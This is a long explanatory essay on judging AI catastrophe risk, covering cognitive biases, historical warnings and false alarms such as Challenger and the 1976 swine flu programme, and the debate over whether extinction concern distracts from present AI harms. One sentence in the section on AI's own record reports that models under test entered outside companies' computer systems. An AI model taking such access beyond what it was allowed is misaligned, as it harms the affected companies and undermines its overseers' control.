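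The absence of a disaster doesn't show that precautions were necessary. A town that spends heavily on keeping elephants away might have had none anyway. To find out whether prevention worked, people need a comparison, such as a similar town that did nothing. No one can compare our world with one in which companies released the same AI systems without safeguards, so years without a catastrophe won't show whether the safeguards were needed.

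### Biases towards alarm

Fear can instead make people overreact to unlikely disasters, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he wrote, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He drew on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a possible electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% therefore increased the amount 18-fold for the money but by less than half for the shock.

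Human extinction is so frightening that some people may react to it in much the same way whether they believe the chance is 10% or 0.01%. The threshold formula leads to very different decisions in those two cases.

People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. In insurance experiments that Gary McClelland and colleagues published in 1993, many people offered nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, others offered far more than the expected loss, and few offered an amount in between. Public debate about AI often looks similar, with one camp treating the danger as zero and another treating it as nearly certain.

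In 1999, Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how a whole society can become alarmed through what they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Repeating a striking claim makes it easier to recall and so more believable, which leads more people to repeat it. Some join in because they take so many other people's belief as evidence, while others hide their doubts to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Campaigners can also start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump in New York State, where they thought public fear in the late 1970s was far greater than the evidence of harm justified.

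Each new open letter or television interview warning about AI makes catastrophe easier to imagine, which could help the warnings spread. But people can also repeat a dismissal until it feels obvious. Andrew Ng's comparison of fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, for example, was easy to remember and repeat. Someone who is worried also has a reason to keep quiet if most of their colleagues think talk of extinction is silly.

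### Does any of this explain scepticism about AI?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, collects and classifies arguments against worrying about AI risk, such as that superhuman AI is too far off to matter or that people could always switch it off. It compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. One plausible cause is self-interest, because researchers' pay and standing depend on progress in AI.

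The survey is a helpful catalogue of arguments but weak evidence about why people make them. Yampolskiy didn't measure any sceptic's motives or test whether people with more money at stake were more sceptical. He also believes that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. Looking for a cure for scepticism makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong, which is in dispute.

Research on how people judge rare events could explain either neglect or exaggerated fear of an AI catastrophe after the fact, but it doesn't predict which one people will show. Many people have used AI for years without coming to harm, so experience may lead them to underrate the danger. But they know of an AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which usually lead people to overrate rare events. Hertwig and Wulff note that experience often has more influence when the two conflict, which would make neglect more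 likely. They also say that their research doesn't cover dangers that nobody has experienced and whose odds nobody can describe, and an AI catastrophe comes close to that.

Experiments on how people see AI risk have so far shown mainly that their worry depends on how the risk is described. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about it. This doesn't show whether readers were too calm before or too worried afterwards, because nobody knows how much worry is right.

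The ostrich effect is a poor explanation for the views of the best-informed sceptics. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated extinction for months and still thought it very unlikely, and Gary Marcus read a book arguing for the danger before he rejected its case. The effect fits the people David Wood complained about a little better, though they may have thought the articles he offered weren't worth their time.

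Even if a bias explains why someone holds a belief, the belief may still be true. This applies both to people who expect a catastrophe and to people who dismiss one. A passenger may be afraid of flying only because they saw a crash on the news, and the plane may still have a faulty engine.

Evidence of bias does affect how much to rely on someone's opinion. Suppose that an AI company's engineers would call their system safe 90% of the time, whether or not it was safe. Their assurance would then be evidence of neither safety nor danger. The same goes for a campaigner who would predict disaster whatever the facts were. Anyone who discovers such a bias should return to what they believed before hearing the opinion, then examine the arguments and test results for themselves.

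## What do past warnings and false alarms teach?

In the AI dispute, people who are worried cite past disasters that experts predicted and managers ignored, while sceptics cite scares that came to nothing. Both kinds of example are easy to find once everyone knows whether the danger was real. It is fairer to judge each decision by what people knew at the time, what the precaution cost, and what else they could have done.

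### A "remote possibility" in 1939

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He realised that if each split released more neutrons, these could split other atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. He wanted American, British and French physicists to keep such results from Germany. Enrico Fermi had also thought of a chain reaction, but he answered "Nuts!" to Szilard's proposal.

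Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe how he and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi's approach guarded against believing something unproven, but not against being caught unprepared. Price's principle, that worse outcomes need less probability to deserve attention, supports Szilard's approach.

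The first precaution was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Secrecy was harder because it depended on other physicists. Fermi agreed to go along with the majority and hold back the results, but he saw no point in doing so after a group in Paris published the same discovery. The Columbia physicists published in April.

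The US government moved slowly. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, who received it in October. A committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, and the money arrived the following spring. Szilard recalled that in the meantime nobody in the country experimented with chain reactions in natural uranium. In the summer of 1940, physicists still could not say whether such a reaction was possible, according to the official history in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*. A team that included Herbert Anderson produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

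Szilard's warning was right about the physics, but he also feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and the German project never came close. The main precaution against a German bomb was to build American ones, which killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody in 1939 could have known how far Germany would get, so the fear may well have been reasonable. Still, people who prepare for a dangerous technology by building it first can cause much of the harm themselves.

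*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI and extinction, retells the exchange with Rabi. The story is memorable partly because the chain reaction worked. If Fermi's 10% estimate was good, about nine in ten such possibilities come to nothing, and few people write about those. The episode is a good argument for spending $2,000 to investigate a 10% chance of disaster, but it doesn't make any other remote possibility more likely.

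### Asteroids and the millennium bug

Asteroids are an easier case because astronomers can calculate the odds. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide, big enough to do worldwide damage, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. It reached that target by 2011 and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. For much of that time, it spent only about $4 million a year on the search.

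The asteroid search was a good precaution because it reduced the uncertainty as well as preparing for the danger. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that a small asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within a week, further observations had cut the figure almost to zero, so nobody had to argue about whose judgement to trust. AI researchers have no comparable measurement that would bring their estimates of the risk closer together.

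The millennium bug was a well-understood fault, but people still dispute whether fixing it was worth the money. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent far less and had about as few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

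Some of the danger was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because it got their ages wrong. But that doesn't show that all the spending was necessary, since it may have been cheaper to let minor systems fail and then repair them. A comparison like the one with Italy could settle a case of the preparedness paradox, but here the countries differed in too many ways. The European Environment Agency looked for unnecessary precautions to include in its first report on early warnings, but it found no case strong enough and left the millennium bug as a possibility for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

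### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

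NASA had many earlier rocket flights to learn from when judging the space shuttle's risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They said that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

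The engineers had also given a specific warning. Price recounts that six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket maker Thiokol, told managers that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill the crew. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but its managers overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

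Suppose that waiting for warmer weather would have cost $1 million and removed the risk, and that losing the shuttle would have cost $2 billion, ignoring the crew. Waiting would then have been worth the cost if the probability of losing the shuttle was above 1 in 2,000. The engineers' estimate was above that threshold, and the managers' was below it. Because a delay would have cost so much less than a lost shuttle, NASA didn't need to be sure that the engineers were right to justify waiting.

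NASA's managers took comfort from earlier flights, in which hot gas had eroded some of the seals but the shuttles had returned safely. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the seals were behaving in a way nobody fully understood, and it could be much worse next time.

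The record of safe flights was also too short to support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100, the shuttle still had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so those flights were only slightly better evidence for 1 in 100,000 than for 1 in 100. A later NASA study, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If that is right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. The whole programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is fairly close to the engineers' estimate.

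Price admits the comparison with AI is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers were warning about a part they had designed, shortly before a scheduled launch, and NASA had procedures for hearing them. People who warn about superhuman AI are describing a machine nobody has built, and in 2023 Price thought no institution yet had the job of judging their advice.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The Challenger managers ignored a warning, but governments can do badly even after accepting one and preparing. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic readiness. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans and more than 200,000 Britons, and both countries had higher death rates than many that ranked below them.

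British planners had concentrated on influenza. They rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and found serious weaknesses, many of which the government had not fixed by 2020. The United States had distributed millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Both governments' plans removed less of the risk than their high rankings suggested, so r in the threshold formula was lower than people thought.

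Scientific research did better. Years of work on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, which can tell cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, helped companies produce effective vaccines within a year against a virus nobody had specifically prepared for. An AI safety plan could still fail if it assumed the wrong kind of system or accident, even if the people who wrote it were right that a disaster was coming.

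### The epidemic that never came

The 1976 American swine flu programme is the best-known case of preparing for a danger that did not arrive. That February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus resembling the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Doctors confirmed 13 cases at the camp, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but nobody found it spreading anywhere else.

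*The Swine Flu Affair* reconstructs the US government's 1976 decision to vaccinate against swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it for the next health secretary. Most members of the government's vaccine committee thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell each other. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

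Preparing was defensible given the odds at the time. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of another like it meant 660 expected deaths. If vaccination prevented half of them, it would cost about $410,000 per life saved, or a little over $2 million in today's money. That is well below the $10 million that US agencies now use to value a life.

But Ford's programme combined two decisions, making the vaccine and injecting it. One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Another, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's reasoning with a table much like the one in the first section of this report. His table showed avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme, and he left out the harm that a vaccine could do if no pandemic came.

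The pandemic never came, and the vaccine did some harm. More than 40 million people received it in ten weeks, and doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 cases. Later research on the link between flu vaccines and the syndrome has been inconsistent. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that more than 4,100 lawsuits followed and that the government paid $83 million in compensation, on top of more than $120 million spent on the programme itself.

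The new health secretary dismissed Sencer, who went on defending the decision. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They thought that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its side effects. But they regretted letting the president announce the programme, because this led people to suspect a political motive and made the programme harder to change or stop.

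Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it. CDC staff had rejected this because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travellers can spread flu across the country in days. Some state officials said afterwards that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak, but that might have been too slow, so waiting was also risky. The government's clearer mistake was starting without deciding what evidence would make it pause or change the plan. Two small studies had already suggested that the virus was mild, and months passed without another outbreak. Vaccination still began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and legal liability.

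### How often are alarms false?

A few famous cases can't show whether governments usually worry too much or too little. To investigate, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 supposed false alarms, mostly from critics of regulation, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Only four met the study's definition of a genuine false alarm, which required that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results for the European Environment Agency.

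| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine false alarms led to warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving food irradiation, and extra maize that farmers planted in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

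The MMR case belongs in the remaining cell of the table of outcomes, where the danger is not real and the authorities do not act on it. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link. The scare still did harm, because many British parents decided not to vaccinate their children.

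Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their evidence can't show that. They started from critics' complaints rather than a complete list or random sample of precautions, so four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. The agency's first volume, which supplied most of the missed dangers, deliberately collected cases in which people had ignored early warnings, so comparing the two collections reveals little about how common either mistake is.

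The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. A precaution against a risk that is still in doubt doesn't count as a false alarm, and neither does a scare that changes people's behaviour without any new regulation. If we count only the real risks and the false alarms, four of the 32 cases were false alarms, or 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 22. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label many uncertain risks as real. Judgements differ on Love Canal, for example, which the review lists as a real risk but Kuran and Sunstein used as their main example of exaggerated fear. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

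The review shows that many of the standard examples of overregulation are poor ones, so anyone who dismisses a warning about AI because "experts always cry wolf" needs better evidence than these lists. But the review is not evidence that an AI catastrophe is more likely, because the safety of saccharin has no bearing on whether people can control a superhuman machine.

### AI's own record

Historical cases are more useful for judging how people make decisions than for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has a full list of comparable warnings from which to calculate how often they prove right, and either side can pick cases that suit it. If people had ignored a warning and humanity had died out, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such cases is poor evidence that such warnings are always wrong.

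AI companies have already had a small false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the delay was excessive, and it seemed more so once far better models were freely available.

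The GPT-2 delay was a much less harmful false alarm than the swine flu programme. Researchers waited nine months for a tool, and OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time. The fear had some basis, since people have used later models for spam and fake news. The most lasting harm may have been to OpenAI's credibility, because critics could cite GPT-2 whenever a company called a new model dangerous.

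In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' computer systems. Nothing close to a catastrophe followed, but space shuttles with eroded seals had also come home safely before the Challenger disaster. We can judge the danger better by whether the companies can explain why their models did this and show that they have fixed the cause than by the safe outcome.

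## Does planning for future AI distract from present harm?

The distraction claim is that some of the time and money spent preparing for an AI catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. In a 2023 opinion piece for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software used to cheat workers out of wages. They called these harms, rather than extinction, the real threat.

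The best-known versions of the claim date from 2023. Many were responses to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published at the end of May. By signing it, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

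### Attention, money, laws and lobbying

Some critics worried that predictions of AI catastrophe distracted the public from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023) that doomsday predictions overshadowed harms researchers had already documented. Elsewhere she called the idea that AI could cause human extinction a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately.

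Joy Buolamwini, who helped expose racial bias in facial recognition, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. The computer scientist Mark Riedl made a similar point about research funding.

Critics also accuse companies of talking about distant dangers to avoid regulation now. *Nature*'s editorial of June 2023 (whose reasoning about risk Huw Price criticized) argued that talk of doomsday suits technology companies because it encourages countries to race for AI, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation, and because it lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. An essay in Tech Policy Press pointed out that Altman signed the extinction statement just as the European Union was preparing rules on privacy, copyright and police use of AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of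 the industry, argues that both promises and warnings about superhuman AI make the companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

Few of these critics explained how the distraction would happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did so in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited budgets, and academics can't study every danger. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a frightening topic can crowd out others. Richards and his co-authors didn't want research on extinction to stop, but they objected to making it a global priority.

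AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which people assume, with some probability, that AGI will exist, and planners then treat its arrival as a fixed constraint on every other policy, even though policy could itself promote or avoid it.

Even when attention is limited, warnings about future AI can leave present harms with more of it. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms. Warnings of extinction then persuade it to spend 150 hours, half of them on catastrophe. Present harms now get 75 hours, so the distraction claim is true. If the warnings had raised the total to 240 hours, split the same way, present harms would get 120, and the claim would be false. The extra hours would have to come from other issues, and Richards and his co-authors also feared for work on climate change and pandemics.

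Suspicion about motives doesn't help much in deciding between these possibilities, because people in the industry have made the distraction claim too. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems, and a Google vice president co-wrote the Noema article.

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

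One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. The P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. These values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

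| What participants rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
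| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, although the effect was not statistically clear when the June experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

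The only result that favours the distraction claim is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not replicate it. Judging by the unadjusted P value, any fall among the June participants was probably no more than about 0.2 points. But those participants were all American, so the May result could still reflect a real effect on British readers.

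These experiments test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses, not whether coverage of one subject displaces coverage of the other. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a newspaper that puts a story about extinction on its front page has to leave another story off. Because the control group read nothing, the differences in the table don't include the effect of losing a story about present harms. Five headlines in one sitting are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more modestly than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

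### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for real-world signs that concern about future AI draws attention away from present harm. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He thought his five kinds of evidence were each weak alone but stronger together.

Grunewald began with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. By contrast, three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November concerned catastrophe. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present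 harms. Grunewald found this reasonable, but still counted the summit as some evidence of distraction.

He then used Google search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organizations. His model accounted for general interest in AI, which raises searches for everything related to it. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, but with rises of 0.3 for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender. These effects are modest, since 0.3 standard deviations is the distance from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

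Grunewald said that the model was not accurate. It assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but a television debate between Bender and someone predicting doom, for example, would raise both. His finding that critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster during the extinction coverage has a similar problem. Whittaker and Bender were well-known opponents of the extinction warnings, so people may have followed them for that reason and not because they cared more about bias.

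The grants are more informative because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another.

| Ford Foundation grant to | Awarded in 2021 | Awarded in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years ($114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($443,000 a year) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over 3 years ($333,000 a year) | $1.1 million over 2 years ($550,000 a year) |

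On 1 November ten American foundations also announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. Talk of extinction had apparently not yet cut off funding for such work. But foundations can take many months to change course, as Grunewald acknowledged, and a few grants are little evidence of what was happening in universities or government research budgets.

Work on present harms and work on future AI may also compete less for researchers than for money. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that the two subjects attract different people. Someone who cares mostly about social justice is unlikely to switch from studying algorithmic bias to studying superintelligence because it gets a lot of press coverage.

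Grunewald's last piece of evidence was a comparison that people often use against the distraction claim. Hardly anyone accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from overfishing or the loss of birds. He wasn't convinced that this proved much, because few environmentalists care only about present harms, and those few sometimes do make that complaint. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, so it is possible that climate change has received too large a share of the attention.

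### Lawmakers and companies

Neither the experiments nor the search data can show how lawmakers divide their time or what companies tell them in private. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tackled both subjects by breaking the distraction claim into premises and looking for evidence on each. They concluded that it was largely unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.)

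On lawmakers, they cited Biden's order and the record of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but not how many more protections they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto could even support the critics, because the time lawmakers spent on that bill produced no protection against either kind of harm. A better test would be to compare the hours of hearings and staff work before and after the warnings of 2023.

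*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The Lords also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Altman's behaviour in 2023 is the usual example of a company using distant dangers to avoid regulation. The Japan Times (2023) recounts that he warned Congress about the dangers of AI and a week later told reporters in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the bloc's rules. A European commissioner accused him of attempted blackmail, and Altman clarified his remarks the next day. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real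 aim was to weaken the EU's law.

Altman's conduct fits that explanation, but he may simply have worried about extinction and disliked the EU's rules. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frightening politicians would be a clever way to avoid regulation. Tobacco and energy companies, by contrast, usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues accept, though, that a company could distract people by talking only about machines that don't exist yet while playing down present harms.

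By 2025 the companies' public arguments had changed. A podcast from Undark (2025) played a technology chief executive's warning that rules holding back American companies would send customers to foreign products. Its hosts recalled that Altman had seemed much more open to regulation a few years earlier. This more ordinary argument against regulation doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, thinks public fear of AI has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, so they now try to shape the rules instead. If she is right, alarm about AI has made it harder for companies to resist regulation, though it may also have given them a say in what the rules are.

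Proving that companies raised the risk of extinction to distract from present harm would require evidence of what they did in private, not just their public statements. Lobbying records, for example, might show that a company supported rules for future systems in exchange for weaker rules on current ones.

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton critics of AI risk probabilities, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had dropped it more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distraction in individual opinions and distraction among the groups that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, campaigners on bias and on catastrophe had helped each other since Biden's order, though they mostly refused to work together.

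### The opposite complaint

People worried about extinction make the reverse accusation. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that disputes over smaller problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others say that "AI safety" came to be associated with policing bias and misinformation, and that politicians who dislike those causes now distrust anything with "safety" in its name.

Richards and his co-authors claimed that putting extinction first may harm work on known dangers, but not the reverse, since dealing with present problems would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is hard to reconcile with their own mechanism, because a regulator whose staff spend all their time checking hiring software for bias has nobody left to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

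Hoes and Gilardi's paper doesn't settle the reverse complaint, that attention to present harm distracts from planning for future AI, because it reports only the effects of extinction headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence. They argue that years of messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction holds public attention less well than nearer harms do, and people who want to prepare for a catastrophe have reason to welcome concern about those harms. But a movement about jobs may win protection for workers and then lose interest, leaving nobody to press for better control of advanced systems.

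### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Competition matters less if the same measure helps with both kinds of harm. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two subjects are closely connected. Anyone worried about the long term should care about the policies and working relationships that people build around today's systems, because these will affect how they handle later ones. People who work on present harms can use long-term forecasts to anticipate new problems.

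Independent audits can address both present and future harms. A law that lets outside experts examine a company's model allows one team to test it for racial bias and another to test whether it deceives its users. Limits on military AI can also serve both purposes. Even Richards and his co-authors, who think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, agree that no autonomous system should have a part in launching nuclear weapons. They also support research on detecting manipulation by AI, which would be useful against both scammers and a superintelligent machine. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* also argues that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction.

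Stix and Maas proposed in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that the two camps settle for what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed applying ordinary risk management methods to AI. They compared society to a chemical company that faces toxic spills this year and the possible end of its business later. Competent managers would plan for both and rate each danger by likelihood and impact. Bias might rate as almost certain but less severe, and runaway AI as unlikely but extremely severe. Taking a risk seriously in this way doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, because one standard response is to tolerate the risk, which amounts to reasoned dismissal.

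The people arguing about AI don't trust each other, and they have no single board to set their priorities, as a company does. Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has linked the first group's ideas to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher admit that such critics are unlikely to fill in a table of risks with their opponents. Even when the two groups support the same remedy, they still compete for money, because testing for bias and testing for deception need different experts, who all have to be paid.

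Some work on present harm competes with preparation for future AI only for money. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data, which may do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. Other measures, such as the open release of models, help with one danger and make the other worse, which creates a conflict over what the law should say.

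When a company releases a model openly, it publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can run, study and alter it. Researchers can look for bias without asking permission, and small companies can compete with large ones. But someone can also strip out the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Richards and his co-authors accept that restricting open release makes sense for preventing an AI from escaping human control, but they object that it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it. Whittaker thinks a handful of technology companies may already have more power than many countries.

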